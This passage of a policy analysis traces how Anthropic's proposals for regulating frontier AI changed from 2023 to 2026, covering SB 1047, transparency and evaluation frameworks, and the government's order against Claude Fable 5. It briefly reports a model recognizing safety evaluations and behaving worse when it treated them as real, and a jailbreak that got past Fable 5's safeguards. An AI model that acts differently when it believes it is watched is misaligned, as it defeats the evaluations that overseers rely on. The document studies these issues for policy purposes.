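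Anthropic's mention of insurance in August also suggests this, but the company did not discuss in either letter what would happen if the damage exceeded a developer's assets.

Some critics also found Anthropic's position on timing inconsistent. If dangerous models might arrive in one to three years, and a competent regulator takes years to build, the state had to start building one in 2024. Anthropic replied that a regulator created too early could do lasting damage. Burdensome or illogical rules might discredit the effort to prevent AI catastrophes, and detailed testing requirements could lock the industry into poor methods. These risks are a better reason to limit a new office's powers at first than to have no office, because officials could have spent the time gaining the experience Anthropic said they lacked.

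The July proposal would also have left the state with few ways to notice an imminent catastrophe. Developers would have published redacted safety frameworks instead of filing documents with a specialist office. The bill's whistleblower protections would have covered only reports of false statements or failures to follow the framework. An employee who believed a model was dangerous even though the company had followed its framework would have had to rely on California's existing protections, which Anthropic did not propose to change. The exception for imminent risks would therefore probably have been less useful in practice than its wording suggested.

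### The veto

The Senate approved the final bill by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Anthropic had predicted in July that a narrower bill would attract broader support. The amendments did not win over the other large developers that opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's reasons differed from Anthropic's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks, and ignored whether they used it in high-risk settings. Anthropic had regarded the focus on large models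 as an advantage because it spared smaller companies.

Newsom's first objection has some merit. The final bill let a state agency update the computing threshold but not lower the $100 million cost threshold, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train. That is a reason to extend the law to such models, but not to exempt the largest ones. His second objection is weaker because the same general-purpose model can write an email for one customer and help another with a cyberattack. The developer's duties also concerned only catastrophic harm.

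Newsom was closer to the bill's supporters on the question that had most concerned Anthropic. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "bad actors" must face clear and enforceable consequences. But he wanted any such law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He announced the same day that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

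## The position from late 2024 to early 2026: disclosure first

In October 2024, the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic still wanted the law to do more than make developers disclose their safety practices. By July 2025, it was asking for little beyond disclosure. Amodei later explained this as a plan to gather evidence first and write stricter rules once the dangers were clearer. The plan depended on recognizing when the evidence was strong enough, but Anthropic did not say how to do that.

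### The October 2024 post

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, while there was still time to prevent AI risks. That period ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Much of the urgency came from rising test scores. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, the best result Anthropic cited had risen from under 2% to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, close to human experts' 81.2%. But Anthropic acknowledged that a frontier model still gave someone seeking a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon relatively little help beyond existing software and the internet, though that help was growing quickly. The case for acting soon therefore still relied on extrapolation, as it had in 2023.

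Anthropic wanted regulation to have three elements:

1. **Transparency.** Developers would publish a safety framework and the results of risk evaluations for each new generation of models. There would also be "some mechanism to verify the accuracy of these statements", because outsiders had no way to check whether a company was following its own policy.
2. **Incentives for better practices.** Regulators could list the dangers that a framework had to address and leave the details to companies, or they could set standards for the framework itself. They could also compare companies' frameworks and hold to account any company that was obviously below the best practice. Anthropic was unsure which method would work best but felt strongly that it should be flexible.
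3. **Simplicity and focus.** The rules should be easy to understand and impose no burden unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's reason for the second element was that "Transparency alone does not guarantee robust policies". Amodei had made the same point to Newsom in August.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 applied regardless of whether people used a model in high-risk settings. Anthropic answered a similar objection by pointing out that companies sell products such as Claude and ChatGPT for every purpose. It added that the underlying model is easier to track, because training it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Anthropic thought rules for particular uses might make more sense for businesses that build their own products on a model.

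Amodei also still wanted testing to be compulsory. On 20 November 2024 he spoke at an AI safety summit in San Francisco organized by the US Commerce and State Departments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) quotes him as saying "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", though with requirements flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The American and British AI safety institutes had just published their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had submitted voluntarily. Amodei said that nothing ensured companies followed their own safety plans. Public attention and employees' concern put some pressure on them, but he did not think this would be enough.

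### The two submissions of March 2025

Four months later, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the law should require developers to test AI systems for critical national security risks if there was evidence that the systems posed them. The government first needed to be able to produce and weigh such evidence. Anthropic made this proposal on 6 March, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting suggestions for an AI Action Plan. In the same submission, it said it expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks.

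To build that ability, Anthropic recommended that the administration keep the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce, have NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, provide classified computing facilities, and hire people who understood both AI and national security.

Anthropic already had some evidence to offer. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released freely online, answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intentions were plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security, but a later model of the same kind might be. This is a good argument for government testing in particular, because an American agency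 can test any model it can download, including one from a Chinese developer that an American disclosure law may not reach.

Much of the submission concerned keeping AI technology from adversaries:

- **Export controls.** Anthropic wanted the government to restrict sales to China of the H20, a chip that existing rules did not cover. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting a data center with more than 50,000 American chips. Anthropic also wanted a lower limit on orders that needed no license, which then stood at 1,700 advanced chips, or about $40 million worth, for many countries.
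- **Security at AI companies.** The government would share intelligence about threats over classified channels, speed up security clearances, and have NIST write security standards for AI data centers. It would encourage companies to adopt stronger protections through the terms of federal contracts.

Anthropic's summary of the submission lists six areas, and disclosure of safety practices is not one of them. The company addressed disclosure later in March, when it replied to a draft report from the frontier-model working group that Newsom had set up after his veto. Anthropic called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact means of growing the evidence base" and said it could also increase consumer trust. It noted that no law required a frontier developer to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or to publish its tests, and that some therefore did not.

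In June 2025, Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard as an alternative to a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). When the White House published its Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed the attention to safety testing but still called transparency standards and strict export controls "crucial next steps".

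### The 2025 transparency framework

By then Anthropic had published its own proposal, the 2025 transparency framework. It announced this on 7 July in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) as an interim step while industry, governments and researchers spent "months to years" agreeing on safety standards and evaluation methods. Congress, a state or an international body could adopt the framework. The full text, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, is two pages long.

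The duties would apply only to the largest developers of frontier models. Legislators would identify them by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Anthropic did not fix the thresholds and invited start-ups to comment on them. Its examples were annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. The spending test could cover a company that has raised billions to train models but has sold almost nothing.

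Before deploying a model, a developer would have to write and follow a safety framework, which Anthropic called a Secure Development Framework, and publish it on its website. The framework would have to identify the models it covered, describe how the developer would assess and reduce catastrophic risks, explain how the developer could change the framework, name a responsible executive, and describe how employees could raise concerns. The developer would decide what to write on each of these topics. Before each deployment, it would confirm that it had put the framework into practice, and it would keep old versions for at least five years.

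Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and serious harm from models acting on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. It did not cover cyberattacks by people using AI, although the company had discussed cyber risks at length in October 2024. A law with this definition would not have required the company to disclose how much Mythos Preview could help a human hacker, which became Anthropic's main evidence for stricter rules.

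California's SB 53 did cover cyberattacks, and the compliance framework Anthropic announced in a December 2025 post included cyber offense. But when Anthropic restated its federal proposal in that post, it again named only weapons and model autonomy.

**System cards.** A developer would have to publish a system card when it deployed a new model or added a substantial new capability to an existing one. The card would summarize the tests, their results and the safeguards that the safety framework required. Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, but would have to briefly identify and justify each omission.

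The developer would publicly certify that it was complying with its own framework. The proposal did not require anyone outside the company to check this, so it lacked the means of verification that Anthropic had asked for in October. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "Self-assessment is not enough" and recommended mandatory independent evaluation.

**The ban on false statements.** Anthropic relied mainly on making it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance, rather than on outside checks. It reasoned that if lying was clearly a violation, existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported it, and enforcement could concentrate on deliberate misconduct. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a developer would have 30 days to correct them. This grace period makes more sense for a company that has forgotten to publish a document than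 for one that has skipped a promised safety test, because in the second case the public may already be using the model.

Anthropic had now dropped most of the second element of its October post, along with its July 2024 proposal that, after a catastrophe, courts should consider the quality of the company's framework. A company with a weak framework would have risked only ordinary lawsuits.

The framework would still have had some value, because several leading developers already published similar policies voluntarily and the law would have stopped them from withdrawing those policies. Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 would keep such commitments from being "abandoned quietly" as models became more capable or competition grew.

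The 2025 transparency framework would have stopped a developer from secretly removing a safeguard it had promised, but not from removing it openly. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described filters that detect and block answers useful for making biological weapons. For some Claude models, these filters accounted for nearly 5% of the total cost of running the model. No law required companies to use them, and Amodei worried that competitors would remove theirs to save money. Under the transparency framework, a developer that had promised such filters could have removed them after rewriting its safety framework and publishing the new version.

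### The argument against fixed standards

Anthropic opposed detailed government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". The GPQA scores it had cited in October support this. A law passed in late 2023 could have used GPQA to identify models with unusual scientific ability, but within a year the best models were close to the experts' score and the test was becoming less useful for telling them apart.

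Amodei reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of Anthropic's safety evaluations as tests. When researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it treated an evaluation as real, the model behaved worse. A good result on a behavioral test may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

Anthropic had also found it difficult to write lasting rules for itself. In the June 2026 essay published with Anthropic's two frameworks, Amodei warned that under a fixed list of requirements, the ones that mattered very little could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. He wrote that the company had seen this happen several times with its Responsible Scaling Policy, but gave no breakdown to support the figure. A law is harder to correct than a company policy, as Anthropic had argued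 over SB 1047.

These are good reasons not to write particular tests into a statute, but weaker reasons to avoid mandatory testing, because a law can require outside testing and let an agency update the tests. The flexible but mandatory testing that Amodei wanted in November 2024 would have worked much like this. The reasons also don't rule out the October post's option of letting regulators name the dangers and companies choose the methods.

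### Evidence first, stricter rules later

Amodei's broader argument for disclosure concerned the risks themselves. As he reconstructed it in the June 2026 essay accompanying Anthropic's proposals, it went as follows:

1. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become very dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it and reduce it.
2. A law written at that stage was likely to create pointless duties and miss the most important risks.
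3. Disclosure would let the public and scientists see the risks as they emerged.
4. Once the risks were clearer, legislators could use this evidence to write rules aimed precisely at them.

He linked this to two older ideas. One, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information they need to make complicated economic decisions. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma explains why early rules may address the wrong problems, but it is also a reason not to wait for the evidence.

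The reconstruction fits 2025 better than the earlier years, since Amodei had called for compulsory tests in both 2023 and 2024. But he made the argument before Mythos Preview. In his January 2026 essay, he recommended limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones, and added that an honest search had to be able to find that there was no danger. Frazier (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, thought that applying the essay's principles could make AI governance more reasoned and evidence-driven.

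The plan works only if disclosure produces the right evidence. Under the 2025 transparency framework, developers would have chosen their own tests, so a system card might have reported no danger either because the model was safe or because the developer had not tested it thoroughly. The framework also omitted cyberattacks, which was a more basic problem. Anthropic opposed fixed rules because they might miss the most important risks, but a disclosure law that specifies which risks to disclose can miss them too.

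The evidence also has to arrive early enough for legislators to use it. When Anthropic published the framework in July 2025, it forecast that powerful AI was perhaps a year and a half away. Amodei later wrote that Congress can take several years to act. California's disclosure law had been in force for just over three months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and there was no federal equivalent. Compulsory disclosure contributed little to the findings about the model, since Anthropic had been publishing its test results voluntarily for years. Still, Anthropic found clear evidence of a dangerous ability before it knew of any catastrophe, as the plan required.

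The hardest requirement is a way to tell when there is enough evidence. In January 2026 Amodei said that much stronger government action would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough knowledge of the danger to write rules that might help. Both conditions are sensible, but he did not say how much evidence would meet them or who would decide.

Amodei wrote that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI models might be doubling or tripling a person's likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Because of this risk, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Yet in July it called for a law requiring only disclosure, apparently because it thought the evidence was too weak to justify requiring similar safeguards of other developers. The following January, Amodei thought the time for a targeted law on biological weapons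 "may be approaching soon".

Amodei treated Anthropic's own safeguards and laws differently because Anthropic spends its own money when it adopts a safeguard, while a law imposes costs on companies that doubt the danger and might be right. That justifies asking for more evidence before passing a law, but it does not explain how much more is needed.

Congress could have dealt with part of the problem in 2025 by passing a law that made outside testing compulsory once a model reached a specified level of ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already worked similarly, requiring stricter safeguards for models that crossed certain thresholds. Such a law would have let legislators finish the slow work before the danger appeared. But someone would still have had to determine when a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic struggled to do this even with full access to its own models, and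 AiNews reported that it acknowledged continuing difficulty when it revised its policy in February 2026. Legislators relying on redacted summaries would have found the task even harder.

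## The power to block a release: June 2026 against the earlier positions

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted governments to be able to act against a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. The Advanced AI Framework describes fines, bans on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use, but Anthropic offered the strongest of these powers only as options for legislators to consider. The framework does not include the requirement Amodei wanted in 2023, that a model pass a test before release.

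### Recommended penalties and optional powers

Anthropic recommended three enforcement provisions for every government, whatever else it decided:

- A developer may not make intentionally false or materially misleading statements about its required tests, its disclosures or its compliance with its safety framework.
- A government agency can seek civil penalties from a developer that skips a required evaluation, does not publish a safety framework or does not report an incident. The penalties rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide annual revenue.
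- Employees and contractors can raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and the company may not retaliate against anyone who reports to the authorities in good faith.

SB 1047 based its fines on the cost of developing a model, so a first violation involving a $100 million model carried a maximum fine of $10 million. Anthropic did not suggest a percentage of revenue, but a 1% fine on a developer earning $20 billion a year would be $200 million. In *AI #173*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned that a government relying only on fines would need large ones.

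These provisions would all apply before any harm occurred, but none of them depends on how dangerous a model is. A developer could run every test, publish alarming results and still release the model without owing a fine under these provisions, as long as it had not misrepresented what its safety framework allowed.

The power to stop such a developer appears separately, under the heading "possible approaches". An agency would read the developer's system cards and risk reports, along with the independent evaluator's findings, and look for any of four violations:

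1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards. The harm must involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated research that could make the other three worse.

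Most items on the list protect the quality of the evidence, and only a finding of significant risk concerns the danger itself. Without the protections for evidence, a developer could avoid a bad finding by hiring a friendly evaluator or by giving a strict one only two days with the model.

If the agency found a violation, it could seek a fine for deploying a model with inadequately controlled risks. It could also prohibit the developer from deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could make the developer restrict the use of models already deployed.

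The power to block a release is limited because the prohibition applies to further models. If a developer with a clean record released a dangerous model, the agency would usually have had no grounds to block that release, but it could block the next one.

Anthropic also listed three safeguards against misuse of these powers:

- **Court enforcement.** The agency could not impose a remedy itself and would have to sue for it. For imminent catastrophic risks, the law could allow temporary measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them, or it could speed up the lawsuit.
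- **Limited discretion.** The agency could act only on the listed violations, and never on its own assessment of the risk.
- **Consistent treatment.** The agency would hold equally capable models to the same standards and could not favor or penalize a developer for unrelated reasons. Developers could challenge a remedy through an expedited court review.

Legislators could combine the remedies and safeguards as they saw fit. They could also begin with a "lighter-touch" system and reconsider it as models became more capable and evaluators more experienced. Anthropic did not describe the lightest version it would accept. Since its stated aim was to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, a law that imposed only fines might qualify.

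There are good reasons for leaving open whether a government can block a release. States and other countries might also use the framework, and their agencies and courts have different powers. Anthropic also said it was more confident about some parts than others. But it advertised the framework as "regulatory authority with teeth", and a legislature could adopt every provision under the "recommended" headings without creating any power to block a model.

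### A model with a biological risk

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot and concludes in its risk report that the biological risk is low. The independent evaluator finds that users can get around the safeguards with moderate effort, and that the model then gives a trained biologist substantial help in making a dangerous virus. It publishes a review that calls the risk significant, though nobody has yet tried to make the virus.

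If the law lets the agency act directly, the agency can fine the developer and block the release of its next model until the developer repairs the safeguards. In cases it considers extreme, the agency can also order the developer to limit the current model, perhaps by turning off detailed answers about viruses for everyone except verified laboratories. The developer can challenge an order in court, but has to comply in the meantime unless the law suspends the order.

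If the agency must go to court, it asks a judge for the same remedies. While the case continues, the chatbot normally stays available and the developer can release its next model. The agency can move faster only if the risk is imminent and the law provides for temporary measures or a fast-tracked lawsuit. As in 2024, Anthropic did not define "imminent". It also did not suggest how long a temporary measure should last.

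A rule that the agency may not rely on its own risk assessment changes little in this example, because the evaluator has already made the necessary finding. The rule matters if the evaluator clears the model. If government scientists with classified knowledge of biological weapons thought the evaluator had missed something, the agency couldn't act on their opinion. It could only look for a fault in the evaluation, such as the evaluator's lack of expertise. The rule would keep officials from inventing a risk to punish a company, but it could also make them ignore the best evidence available.

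Anthropic also wrote that, ideally, a government agency would be able to evaluate models itself, and that the agency might eventually replace private evaluators. If the agency that enforced the law also did the evaluations, it could make the finding of significant risk on its own, and the limit on its discretion would do little to constrain it. A legislature that wanted both government evaluations and that limit would need to assign evaluation and enforcement to separate agencies.

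Anthropic's earlier proposals would have led to quite different results:

| Proposal | Could the developer release the model? | What could the government do after the evaluator's finding? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Only if it passed the required safety tests | Recall it, if the law included the recall power Amodei supported |
| July 2024 | Yes, if the developer had published a safety framework and followed it | Nothing, unless the risk was imminent and catastrophic |
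| July 2025 | Yes, if the developer had published a safety framework and a system card | Nothing, if the developer had been honest and had followed its framework |
| June 2026 | Yes, unless the agency had already barred it from further releases | Fine the developer, bar its next release or, in an extreme case, restrict this model, if the legislature had granted these powers |

The 2023 proposal gives the most protection here, but only if the pre-release tests are as good as the evaluator's later work. The model will still pass if those tests miss the weakness in its safeguards.

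Under the proposals of 2024 and 2025, the government might never have learned of the risk, because neither required an outside evaluation. A developer could have commissioned one voluntarily, but under the 2024 proposal, victims' lawyers could have used the evaluator's warning after a catastrophe to argue that the developer had not taken reasonable care. That possibility might have encouraged a conscientious developer to fix the problem and discouraged a less conscientious one from hiring an evaluator.

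### How much changed from 2024 and 2023

Anthropic largely reversed its 2024 position on enforcement before harm. In its July letter on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wanted to limit such enforcement to cases of dishonesty, a missing safety framework or an imminent catastrophe, and to remove the proposed state agency. In June 2026 it put an agency at the center of its plan. Under the plan's optional powers, that agency could seek a fine from a developer that had been honest and followed its own framework, if the remaining risk was too high.

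Anthropic kept its earlier view that developers should decide how to make their models safe. Under the 2026 proposal, they would still write their own safety frameworks, and the agency would act on the remaining risk without prescribing particular precautions. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, and it proposed none in 2026. It had also worried in 2024 that an agency might follow a political agenda, which the proposed limits on the agency's discretion address.

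Those limits also distinguish the court option from the injunctions that Anthropic called "a vector for overreach" in August 2024. California's attorney general could have sought them based on the state's own view of the risk, whereas an agency with limited discretion would need a finding from the developer or an independent evaluator.

In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) left room for stricter rules once the industry's practices matured. By June 2026 they had not matured as much as it had envisaged, and Anthropic acknowledged in the framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It therefore gave developers six months to engage an evaluator and suggested a lighter start, but it no longer treated immature methods as a reason to wait.

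Like the 2023 proposals, the 2026 framework would make evaluation compulsory and let the government intervene before a disaster. It is narrower in that it covers only four catastrophic risks, leaving out subjects such as bias and copyright, and omits the checkpoints during training that Amodei had wanted. Amodei had also accepted that strict tests might slow AI development, whereas Anthropic now said that the duties were designed to preserve "the conditions for continued innovation". The 2026 framework also sets out who would stop a model, on what grounds, and how a developer could appeal, all of which the 2023 proposals had left open.

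The largest difference from 2023 is that the June 2026 framework does not require a model to pass a test before release. This is easy to miss in the essay Amodei published with it, which proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers. Amodei wrote that frontier models should undergo testing and auditing, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high standards. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* took the comparison literally and reported that models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release.

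Under the framework, a developer does not need the agency's permission to deploy a model, and there is no minimum score. The developer publishes a system card when it deploys a model for general access, and an evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which may be nearly six months old. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe, but an AI developer can sell a model until an assessment finds it dangerous and the agency acts.

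The essay is also firmer about the safeguards. Amodei wrote that there "must be protective measures" against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, while the framework lists them among the options that legislators can leave out.

Anthropic therefore asked for weaker controls at the point of release than it had in 2023. Requiring models to pass before release would take tests that reliably separate safe models from dangerous ones, and poor tests might hold up many harmless models. But acting after release does not work once a developer has published a model's weights, as Amodei had told the Senate. In the chatbot example, the agency could still fine the developer and stop its next release, but an order to restrict access would come too late if people had already downloaded the model.

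A legislature could solve this by requiring an evaluation before any release of weights, or before the release of any model much more capable than its predecessors. Either requirement would fit with the rest of the framework, but Anthropic recommended neither.

### Models used only inside the company

A power to block releases would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and a developer can use a model this way for months. An employee could steal or misuse the model, or the model could act against the developer's wishes while doing research on the company's computers. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's proposals "entirely ignore" the internal development and deployment of frontier models, which he considers one of the main ways things could go wrong.

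Anthropic's framework partly covers internal use of models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use. A developer's risk reports would have to cover any internal model that was substantially riskier than those it sold, and the evaluator would have access to the developer's "most capable models". If the evaluator found that internal use posed a significant risk, the agency could arguably treat this as a violation, because Anthropic elsewhere uses "deployment" to include internal use.

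The objection is stronger against the remedies. A ban on deploying further models might not stop a company from training them, and Anthropic did not list a power to halt training. It also left unclear whether an order to restrict a deployed model could apply to the developer's own staff. A company could reasonably argue that the agency had no authority over its private research, so a law would have to settle the question explicitly.

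Another problem is that risk reports would appear only every six months, although Anthropic said they might have to become more frequent. If a developer began using a new model internally just after one report, it could run the model for almost half a year before describing it in the next. This delay matters most for automated research, because a developer could use AI to speed up its work on even more capable models without selling anything. The checkpoints Amodei proposed in 2023 would have given outsiders an earlier warning.

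### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic soon had direct experience of a government blocking a model. On 9 June 2026, the day before it published the policy frameworks, the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

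At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from distributing either model to any foreign national. Export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

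The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if such a narrow jailbreak were generally grounds for withdrawing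 a model, almost all new releases would stop, because no developer knew how to prevent every jailbreak.

Administration officials blamed the order on Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked the company to fix or withdraw the model and issued the order "reluctantly" after it refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's complaint that the company's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

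Negotiations ended the dispute within three weeks. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often.

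The government kept some leverage when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic had first agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required such approval for AI models in general.

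Most of the technical details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. It reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the original safeguards seem a weak reason to shut down the model, unless officials had information they did not share.

### Whether the safeguards would have helped

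Some critics thought Anthropic had got what it wanted. In *Did Anthropic Ask for This?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) compared the order with Amodei's essay line by line. The government had blocked a model, Amazon had supplied a third-party assessment, and the risk concerned cybersecurity, which was on Amodei's list. Gyges argued that protection against political or arbitrary decisions already existed because Anthropic could sue.

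The comparison fails on several points. Anthropic wanted evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, but Amazon offers Claude through its cloud service and competes with Anthropic. A violation would require the evaluator to find a significant risk of catastrophe after taking all of a model's safeguards into account, so a fault in those safeguards would not be enough. Gyges also wrote that Anthropic had never, to his knowledge, proposed protections beyond the ordinary courts, but the framework includes expedited review and limits on the agency's discretion.

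The rule on consistent treatment might have helped Anthropic most. If GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's demonstration, an agency would have had to explain why it restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5. Under the court option, it would also have had to defend its evidence before a judge, whereas the June order gave no specific reasons.

Gyges made a stronger argument in warning that a company that asks for a government power cannot choose who will use it. Anthropic's statement of 12 June insisted that any blocking power belong to a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Yet two days earlier it had presented the safeguards that might create such a process as optional. A legislature could have adopted the power to restrict deployed models without the court requirement or the limits on discretion and still followed the framework as written. The order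 is a good reason to make the safeguards compulsory.

Mowshowitz also saw a danger in the exception for imminent risks. The government had just treated Fable 5 as an imminent risk and taken it down at about 90 minutes' notice, although he thought no such risk existed. A temporary order under Anthropic's proposal could do the same. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, so a law allowing temporary orders to last 30 days without a court's approval could have let the government cause the same disruption legally. A limit of a few days would offer much more protection, as would a requirement to show the developer the evidence at once.

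A new law might also leave the old powers in place. The Commerce Department acted under export controls, and nothing in the framework's enforcement section would restrict their use. Officials who found the new process too slow or too demanding could use export controls again. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new process the only way to block a model on these grounds, at least for customers inside the United States.

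Even without a formal power to block releases, the government had some control over them. In late June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It did so within three weeks of publishing a framework that did not require testing before release. It also asked for laws that applied equally to every frontier developer.

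### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense is a less encouraging example of what courts can do. Earlier in 2026, the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Bove reports that it did so after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

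Officials used the designation, a security label, against a developer after a disagreement about how the government could use its models. That is close to the abuse that Anthropic's rule on consistent treatment would forbid, since a dispute over contract terms has nothing to do with how a model performs in a safety evaluation. However, the designation did not block a release, and a government may choose its suppliers.

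SE Gyges considered the designation a political power grab and wrote in June that the courts so far appeared to agree. But a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

Even a developer that won its lawsuit could lose much of its model's value if the model had to stay off the market for months first. Expedited review would reduce that loss, but judges would still have to decide how far to trust the government's account of a security risk. How well court review protected developers would therefore depend heavily on whether the law required officials to produce an independent evaluator's finding.

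## Duties on developers and public preparedness: what is new and what is kept

Most of the Advanced AI Framework concerns routine duties, although its most disputed part is the power to block a release. Developers of frontier models would have to test them for a few grave risks, publish the results, let outsiders check them and protect the models from theft. By June 2026, state law already imposed many of these duties, and Anthropic had adopted others as company policy. The main additions are public risk reports and compulsory outside evaluation.

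The final provisions of SB 53 appear in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and those of New York's RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). They compare with Anthropic's proposals as follows:

| Subject | Anthropic's 2024 letters | 2025 transparency framework | State law (SB 53 and RAISE) | June 2026 |
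|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | Over 10²⁶ training FLOP and over $100 million in training costs | Computing threshold left open; as examples, about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Over 10²⁶ training FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Over 10²⁵ training FLOP, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
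| Risks | Misuse such as biological weapons and cyberattacks; destructive autonomous action | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful model autonomy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research |
| Safety framework | Publish one; developer chooses the contents | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one covering ten subjects | Publish and follow one covering four subjects; certify compliance every year |
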